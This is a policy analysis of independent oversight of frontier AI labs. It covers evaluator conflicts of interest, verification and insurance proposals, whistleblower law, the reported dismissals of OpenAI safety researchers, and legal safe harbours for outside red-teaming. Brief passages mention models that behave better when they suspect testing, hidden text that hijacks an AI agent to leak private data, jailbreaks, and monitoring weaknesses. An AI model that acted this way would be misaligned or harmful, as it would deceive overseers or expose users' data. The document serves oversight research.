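Goodfire's work at OpenAI is the hardest of the four embedded projects to classify. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve their models, which could make the models safer. But a company that helps to debug a training run shares responsibility for how the run turns out, and gains little by announcing that it went badly. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that people may call a hired consultant a "third party" even though the work isn't really external, because the company pays for it. The paper gives the example of the hiring-software company HireVue, which controlled publication of its consultants' audit, leading to conflicting accounts of what the audit had found.

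Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Turning down so much money is evidence that its founders care about staying independent. Even so, a lab that has considered buying an assessor might do so again, and the assessor's founders know that a hostile report could cost them a fortune. A rule that stops a lab from buying an assessor for a year or two after a review would reduce the temptation to go easy on the lab.

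OpenAI could avoid the confusion by describing Goodfire as a safety contractor and counting only the other three organisations as reviewers. Outsiders would then have a better idea of how much independent scrutiny OpenAI was getting.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can dismiss

Most proposals for making reviewers more independent change at least one of the three things that the Gujarat researchers changed.

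| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who can dismiss the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reviews today | The lab | Donors or the lab, which may also supply free computing | The lab |
| Licensed verification organisations | Usually the lab, from an approved list | Usually the lab | The lab, while the state controls the licence |
| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer, which the lab chooses | The lab, through its premiums | The insurer, though the lab can change insurers |
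| Government institutes | The government | Taxpayers | The government |
| Common fund with random assignment | A public body, by lottery | All the labs, through a levy | The public body |

### Licensed verification organisations

The proposal with the most support among lawmakers would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether AI developers meet safety goals that the government sets. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In her "regulatory markets", developers must buy oversight from private regulators, which the government licenses and holds to account. The policy analyst Dean Ball has proposed a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom turned his version into model legislation.

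Supporters argue that legislators and government agencies understand frontier AI less well than the labs do, and that their detailed rules will soon be out of date, while competing specialists could update their tests much faster. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that one body would build the system, another would test it and a third would set the standard. In Fathom's model, companies volunteer for verification in return for a mark of trust and more legal certainty. A lab that expects to fail would have little reason to volunteer, so a purely optional scheme may miss the labs that most need checking.

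The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers in the United States. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball works, supports the bill and says it gives labs two kinds of examiner. A licensed IVO judges whether a lab's safety framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the lab followed it, and a third-party auditor certifies that the lab follows it. The distinction is useful because a lab can follow a poor framework or ignore a good one. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

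An earlier draft of the bill required audits twice a year and protected IVOs from some lawsuits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Without such protection, a small verifier might refuse to certify anyone, since lawsuits over one catastrophe could bankrupt it. But the protection also gives verifiers less reason to be careful.

A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model if an approved private body had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). By the summer of 2026, the Senate had passed the bill by 31 votes to 7, and the bill was now about a state commission on AI safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). By early September, the legislature had passed a version that requires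 the state to certify verification organisations by January 2028, leaving the decision to the governor.

Connecticut has enacted a law creating a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from one of them would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea, and the Illinois legislature has passed a bill, SB 315, that requires independent audits of AI developers.

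The main objection, which AI Frontiers makes, is that labs would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that public companies don't decide for themselves whether their accounts deserve a clean audit. But they do pay their auditors and can replace them, so the comparison also supports the objection.

A licence gives a verifier something to lose, but whether that is enough depends on how many clients it has. Suppose every client pays the same fee. A harsh report costs the verifier one client, while a false report costs it the licence, and with it all of its clients, if someone detects the falsehood. A verifier that cares only about money will tell the truth when:

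chance of detection × number of clients > 1

If the chance of detection is 20%, a verifier needs more than five clients before honesty is more profitable than dishonesty. With only two clients, the chance of detection would have to be above 50%. Real verifiers also care about their reputation and conscience, and a lab may keep one that criticises it, so the true threshold is probably lower. But only a handful of companies train frontier models. A licensing system for such a small market would need frequent re-checks and a government willing to put one of very few verifiers out of business.

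Verification can also fail because its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have covered too little to change employers' behavior. If a certificate also helps a lab in court, a weak test could leave the public worse off than no test.

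### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes that governments instead require labs to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates how dangerous a model is will have to pay for the damage, so it has a financial reason to examine the lab properly. A lab could look for a lenient insurer, but leniency would cost that insurer money. This gives insurers an important advantage over verifiers that are paid whether or not their certificates turn out to be right.

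The argument is weakest for the largest risks. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. An insurer with $5 billion of capital can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $5 million a year. Its financial stake is one-twentieth of the expected harm, and it has no financial reason to prevent harm that would leave nobody alive to make a claim.

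Insurers are also reluctant to take on these risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents and a federal backstop for catastrophes that private insurers can't cover. A backstop might make insurance available, but insurers would then have less of their own money at stake in the cases that matter most. CSIS also wants governments to license IVOs, so it evidently doesn't expect insurers to do all the checking.

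*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests a mutual insurer that puts the frontier labs' own money at risk. It would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. Labs know more about each other's technology than an ordinary insurer does, and each would have a reason to stop the others from being reckless. But members normally own and govern a mutual insurer, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter says that labs should neither own nor govern their embedded evaluators. Labs that might all have to pay for a disaster could also agree to keep quiet about a near miss. Dattani also has a stake in the debate as a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. An employee of the same company, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, acknowledges that verification linked to insurance could turn into box-ticking.

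None of the verification bills described above would require frontier labs to carry liability insurance, so for now such a requirement is a proposal by researchers and insurers.

### Government institutes

Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States don't need labs' money, and labs can't fire them. They can also handle classified information about weapons, which few nonprofits can. European public bodies are adding expertise too. The Next Web reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

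Independence from the labs does not make an institute effective. AISI could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Raji and colleagues report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which now houses CAISI, regularly tested facial recognition for years without measuring how accuracy varied between demographic groups. It began to do so only after outside researchers had exposed the problem, and it then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men. Gujarat's courts introduced private audits because government inspections were failing.

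A government can have its own reasons to protect a company. Germany's financial regulator filed a complaint against journalists who were right about Wirecard, and a government that sees its AI labs as national champions could be tempted to do something similar. Ministers can also cut a government testing institute's budget after an unwelcome report. Government testers are therefore most useful alongside reviewers whom ministers don't control.

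### A common fund

A common fund is the remedy closest to the one that worked in Gujarat. Every frontier lab would pay a levy into it, a public body would assign reviewers at random from a list of qualified teams, and other teams would repeat some of the reviewers' work. A proposal in Tech Policy Press for funding independent assessments is based on the same concern, since many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess.

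Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. At AVERI's budgeted cost per person, 100 full-time reviewers would cost about $46 million a year. Five labs splitting this equally would each pay $9.3 million, very little compared with what the largest labs spend on computing.

Finding enough reviewers for a lottery would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat. The experiment there had 42 audit firms in its first year and hundreds of similar plants, so almost any firm could audit almost any plant. Only a few teams in the world can investigate a frontier training run, and they specialise. A lottery that sent a biosecurity team to study deception would produce an independent report of little value. Many qualified teams also have past or present ties to a lab, and excluding them would leave even fewer. A public body could hold a separate draw for each specialty, but some draws might have only two or three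 entrants.

Re-checking is also harder. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the choice of analysis. Two honest teams could reach different answers from the same data, so a bonus for agreement would mainly encourage reviewers to copy each other. Re-checks would work better on narrower questions, such as whether a test was run as described, whether the score is right, and whether the report left out results the reviewer had seen.

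Lawmakers could add much of this to the existing verification bills. The licensing body would choose which IVO examines each lab, set the fee in advance, and pay another team to repeat a random sample of the tests. Labs would still pay for verification, as plants in Gujarat do, but could no longer replace a verifier for giving them a bad report.

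## What happens to AI lab staff who talk to outsiders?

Even a reviewer who is independent of the labs has to rely on employees whom a lab can fire. METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew on about fifteen interviews with the company's staff. The public learned that OpenAI's safety team was short of computing power only because Jan Leike wrote about it when he resigned. Until May 2024, many people leaving OpenAI would have risked losing a great deal of money by writing something similar.

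### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The promise lasted for life, and signers could not reveal that it existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement covered opinions about public facts as well as the secrets that an ordinary confidentiality agreement protects. A former safety researcher who signed could not have told anyone that they found a new system card misleading.

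Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would handle very advanced AI responsibly, and he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he stood to lose at nearly $2 million. He said it made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

The journalist Kelsey Piper published OpenAI's exit terms in Vox on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then obtained company documents, signed by Altman, that let OpenAI take back vested equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard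 exit papers. Former staff still had to keep the company's secrets, but OpenAI released them from the clause unless it also bound the company.

Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat of losing it may have kept people quiet. Nobody knows how many former employees had something to say and signed anyway. In July 2024, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of that company's severance agreements had also included non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

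On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former lab employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, and six of the 13 withheld their names. The letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted, asked AI companies for four commitments:

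1. They would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop criticism about risks.
2. They would give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff criticise them openly, as long as trade secrets stayed safe.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

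OpenAI responded that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But a company hotline meets only part of the second demand. The fourth demand is the hardest for a lab to accept, because an employee would decide for herself when the other channels had failed. The signatories also described no specific danger they had seen, and their confidentiality agreements may well be the reason. Readers therefore could not judge how serious the problem was.

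That summer, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. They alleged that the company's agreements made employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get OpenAI's consent before giving information to federal regulators. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked Altman how OpenAI protected whistleblowers, so they could judge whether the federal government needed to step in.

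### Dangers that break no law

In most of the United States, a private employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason. Whistleblower laws limit this power, but most that cover private-sector staff protect only reports of particular kinds of illegal conduct. Falsifying accounts is illegal, but testing a dangerous model with too little monitoring may not be, so an employee who reports a lab for doing so may not be protected.

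Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face breach to illustrate the gap in legal protection. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee if she had foreseen the danger and warned a government body.

Something close to this happened, except that the employees warned their own executives. Two OpenAI employees said months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. In October, OpenAI replayed the breach with its new monitors and said they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead, which suggests the two employees had identified a real weakness. But running a test with poor monitoring is not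 obviously illegal, so they might have had little protection if OpenAI had fired them for complaining.

Some laws and bills cover more than reports of illegal conduct, or make more of a lab's conduct illegal. None of those in the table pays whistleblowers a reward.

| Law or bill | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or safety colleagues with power to investigate | Court orders and lawyers' fees | In force since January 2026 |
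| New York's labour law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay and sometimes punitive damages | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company and public authorities, or the public in limited cases | Vary by country, but the employer has to justify the dismissal | In force, and covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
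| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees working on AI | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Managers, federal officials and Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Introduced in May 2025, still a bill in August 2026 |
| Amendment to the 2026 defence bill | Employees and contractors | Nearly the same as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Proposed in June 2026, awaiting a vote in August |

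SB 53 narrows the gap by forbidding frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and by requiring the largest of them to follow their own published safety frameworks. A safety researcher who reports a breach of either rule to the attorney general is therefore reporting illegal conduct, and doesn't have to prove that anyone was in danger.

If the lab has broken no rule, the threshold for protection is very high. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face breach fell far short of that. Even an employee who had predicted it exactly would have had to argue that the same weakness could lead to something much worse. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill's "substantial and specific" danger standard. It has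 protected government employees for decades, and courts have not interpreted it as requiring them to wait for a catastrophe.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who is protected. The final version leaves out contractors, as well as employees whose jobs do not involve safety risks. So a contractor who had noticed the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters could not have relied on SB 53. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities or a superior, but it doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal.

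New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers, is due to take effect in January 2027. It has no whistleblower section, but the state's labour law partly makes up for this. The labour law already protects people who report dangers that break no law, and it will also protect those who report breaches of the RAISE Act once that Act is in force. Its main limit is that lab employees in other places, such as San Francisco, can't normally use it.

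The EU directive covers the widest range of people and is the only one in the table that can protect public disclosures. A worker is protected in going public if, for example, the authorities fail to act on a report in time or she reasonably believes the danger is imminent. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law, and most of the people who train frontier models at American labs work outside the EU.

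The federal bills would therefore make the biggest difference. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. He and Chris Coons, a Democrat, then proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Both versions would stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration, where the public would not hear about them. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

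### The firings of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) noted that the company did not say what they had shared or name the outside safety organisation that had allegedly received it.

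Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had also asked METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports what each of them said about the dismissals.

Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak said the company gave him no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

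OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. Wang said that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but that the department never finished removing it.

Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can still follow what the models are doing and why. The researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

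On 8 October, the fired researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They denied giving *The Information* the material for a September article about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They wrote that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or sharply reducing outside auditors' access.

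OpenAI said the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported. The company said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out, and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach.

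According to reports two weeks later, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) described the researchers as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. The researchers maintain that they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

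Someone leaking secrets would have good reason to make messages disappear, but so would someone who valued privacy. Once the messages are gone, they can't prove either side's account. The chats also make it less clear which conversations OpenAI objected to, because Korbak says it objected to those with METR, while the reported chats were with a researcher at Redwood.

OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint. A lab that invites outside evaluators needs to know what information it shares with them, and it can't keep track if employees send material through private chats. Balesni's precautions don't fully address this concern, because he and the company may have disagreed about which details were sensitive. Both accounts could also be partly true, since an employer can find a real breach of its rules in the records of someone it already wanted to remove.

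OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. According to his account, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he had written a memo criticising the company's security, and the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback. Mowshowitz warned that this was only one side of the story. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

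In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They asked for a reply by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one. It has not disclosed which rules it thinks each researcher broke, or on what terms it examined their personal phones.

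OpenAI announced two new METR assessments in November, so one of the researchers' fears did not come true. Their worry about narrower access looks better founded, because Apollo complained in December that OpenAI had cut back its pilot. The effect on colleagues is harder to observe. METR's next contact at OpenAI will know that the company dismissed the last one, and that he blames the dismissal on his conversations with METR. Even if he is wrong, the new contact may well check with a lawyer before answering a difficult question.

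### Would the law have protected Korbak?

Suppose a lab fires an employee in Korbak's position for telling METR about a weakness in how the lab monitors its models. OpenAI denies that this is what happened, but the example shows which disclosures each law would protect.

| Law or bill | Is he covered? | Would the subject qualify? | Would telling METR count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably, as a safety researcher in California | Only if he saw a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | No |
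| New York's labour law | Only if he worked in New York | Probably | No |
| EU directive | Probably only if he worked in the EU | Only if it suggested a breach of EU law | Probably not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if Congress had passed it | Probably | Perhaps |
| Defence-bill amendment | Yes, if Congress had passed it | Probably | Perhaps |

The last column shows the main problem. METR is a private nonprofit, and these laws mostly protect people who go to the government or to someone inside their own company. The EU directive can also protect disclosures to the general public, but a private conversation with an evaluator isn't a public disclosure. So an employee could be safer taking information to California's attorney general than giving the same information to investigators his own employer hired.

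The federal bill is more open to interpretation. Like Sarbanes-Oxley, it would protect a report to a person who works for the employer and has authority to investigate. METR was investigating at OpenAI's request, so a lawyer could argue that it qualified. A court might disagree, since the point of hiring METR was that it did not work for OpenAI in the ordinary sense.

The employee would have a better case if he had also complained to his managers. Under SB 53, he would have to show that a protected complaint contributed to his dismissal. The lab would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway for a legitimate reason. This helps him because the lab holds most of the evidence about its own motives. But if he had broken a rule on confidential information, the lab could use the breach in its defence. A programme manager in Wang's position might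 not reach that stage, because she would first have to show that her job involved assessing or managing safety risks.

Lawmakers could close part of this gap by adding outside evaluators to the list of people staff may safely tell. They could protect only staff who talk to evaluators the lab has already engaged and who have agreed to keep its secrets. A lab could still discipline an employee who passed the same material to a competitor or a friend at another nonprofit. But labs might become even more selective about which evaluators they let in.

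### Could rewards work without recovered money?

Rewards seem to bring more people forward in corporate fraud cases, but in qui tam suits the reward is a share of the money the government recovers. If a lab understates how dangerous its model is, the government may have lost no money, so there may be nothing to share with the whistleblower.

The obvious substitute is a share of the fines, as one of the bills before the New York City Council proposes, but current fines are too small for this to work on its own. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An employee who lost her job might also lose $2 million in equity, about what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Nobody has figures for AI labs, but the studies of qui tam suits put the chance of losing the job at about 44% and the chance of success at 18.5%. At those rates, her expected loss is $880,000, and her expected reward for reporting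 one violation is at most $185,000, even if she receives the whole fine.

| Fine | Her share at 30% | Expected reward | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $300,000 | $55,500 | $880,000 |
| $5 million | $1.5 million | $277,500 | $880,000 |
| $15.9 million | $4.8 million | about $880,000 | $880,000 |

A fine would have to reach almost $16 million before the whistleblower's reward matched the loss. The EU's AI Act allows fines that large. Its maximum for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a lab with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. But EU law doesn't offer whistleblowers a share of the fine.

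Existing reward programmes could also cover some cases. If a lab lied about a model's safety to win a government contract, an employee might be able to bring an ordinary qui tam suit. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, so the sums could be large. If a lab misled its investors about safety, the SEC's programme could apply, even if the lab had not yet listed its shares. Both routes depend on a misleading statement that mattered to a buyer or an investor, so neither would help an employee who knew that a lab had misled only the public.

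A government could instead pay a fixed sum for each confirmed report, perhaps funded by a levy on the labs. This would work for facts that someone can check against records, such as whether a filter was running or whether a survey participant had answered the question, but not for forecasts like Jacob Coxon's, which would probably have earned him nothing despite the attention they attracted. The scheme would also need rules against delaying a report. If confirmed disasters earned more than near misses, an employee who discovered a small problem might profit by letting it grow. The SEC discourages similar delays by reducing awards to people who report unreasonably late.

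Compensating people for what they lose might be a better place to start. Unlike a share of the fines, compensation would not depend on the lab paying a penalty, and it would give employees little reason to invent accusations. Replacing $2 million in equity for each of ten dismissed employees a year would cost $20 million, which a levy on the largest labs could easily cover. The study of unemployment benefits gives some reason to expect that more people would then speak up. But the fund would have to determine why the lab dismissed each person, and in Korbak's case neither side has published enough evidence to show this.

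## What legal protection do outside critics of AI labs need?

A lab can close an outside critic's account, sue her, demand her emails or enforce a contract against her, even though it can't fire her. Her legal risks depend mostly on how she works. Someone who tests a released model without asking is probably breaking the lab's rules. A campaign group that reads only public documents breaks no rules, but a single legal demand can use up its budget. An evaluator working inside a lab has permission to investigate, but may not be allowed to warn anyone about what she finds.

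### Testing without permission

AI labs' terms of service, which every account holder must accept, usually forbid attempts to get harmful output from a model. Safety researchers make such attempts to test the model's safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies prohibited much of the research that had exposed weaknesses in their models.

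Outside researchers are usually penalized by losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. In the case they describe, an artist showed that Midjourney's images copied existing work, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions can cost researchers hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and companies can also ban their credit cards and email addresses. Academics may also need the same account for all their other projects.

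Fear of suspension seems to affect what researchers study. In informal conversations, colleagues told Longpre and his co-authors that they chose milder tests over more alarming ones, or shared their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. As they acknowledge in the paper, these accounts leave out researchers the risk had deterred entirely. The deterrent effect could therefore be larger than the accounts suggest, but nobody has measured it.

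A lawsuit is less likely but could cost far more. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, lets companies sue people who access their computers without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. A lab could argue that a researcher who bypasses a model's safeguards has exceeded hers. Two rulings have weakened that argument. In 2020, a federal judge found that breaking a public website's terms of service was not alone a crime under the Act. A year later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people don't violate the Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain.

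Another US law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, bars people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Security researchers have an exemption. Supporters of AI research asked for a similar one, but in October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it, largely because it thought researchers' problems came from the companies' control of their own platforms. An exemption would not have stopped companies from suspending researchers' accounts.

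When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Companies can also stop research with a threat alone. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered adverts, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

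Security researchers are better protected. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as careful testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability". The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover tests of how a model behaves. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, finding a way to read other users' conversations is clearly security research, but showing that a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested may not be.

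### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, was not to sue anyone for good-faith research. The company would treat the work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any conflicting terms of service. In return, the researcher would avoid harming users, delete any private data she came across, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

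The company could not be the only judge of good faith. If it disagreed with the researcher, she could defend her conduct in court. The promise would be of little use to criminals, since someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would fail the good-faith test.

The second promise, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. This is harder to arrange because a lab's automated filters may receive identical prompts from a researcher and a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. Meta worked with the University of Michigan in a similar way to give researchers access to social media data. Alternatively, a lab could continue to suspend accounts automatically but offer a transparent appeal, preferably to someone independent.

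For most research, vetting in advance would be better, because a suspension can interrupt months of work. But if someone is asking a model detailed questions about pathogens, the lab has good reason to block them first and hear their appeal afterwards. Vetting also leaves the lab some power over who gets access, since it could refuse to work with universities or nonprofits that tend to criticise it.

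*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with a safe harbour at each company, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak that works on one lab's model often works on others.

For decades, researchers and companies have recorded software security flaws in a public list, where each flaw gets a number known as a CVE. OpenAI (2025) assigns these numbers to technical vulnerabilities in its own products, but not to jailbreaks. A critic therefore can't use the list to see how many jailbreaks outsiders have reported to OpenAI, or how quickly the company fixed them.

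### What the labs promise now

Before the 2024 proposal was published, OpenAI responded to a draft by extending its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In 2026, HackerOne offered companies a standard *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue over good-faith AI research and to exempt that research from conflicting terms of service. Anthropic runs its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, through HackerOne, but the policy Anthropic published there in May 2026 is much narrower than this statement.

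| | Longpre and colleagues' proposal | HackerOne's AI statement | Anthropic's bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are jailbreaks covered? | Yes | Yes, on systems the company includes | No |
| Who decides whether the researcher acted in good faith? | Not the company alone | Not the company alone | Anthropic alone |
| When can she publish? | Usually 90 days after reporting the flaw | No rule | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
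| Is her account safe? | The company tries not to penalise it and offers an appeal | No promise | No promise |

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* advises that a company should not decide unilaterally what counts as good faith, but Anthropic reserves that decision for itself in its policy. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules, and later changes to the policy don't affect flaws they have already disclosed. It also says it fully supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But the policy sets no deadline for the written confirmation, so a researcher who never receives it has no clear date after which she can publish.

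Anthropic asks people who find jailbreaks to email them to a separate address. That is a sensible way to get flaws fixed, but the policy's safe harbour doesn't cover people who report jailbreaks this way.

The public bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers several dangers specific to AI, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private data. Such an attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in private campaigns that OpenAI runs on particular dangers. OpenAI says that testers accepted for one of these campaigns, on biological risks, have to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

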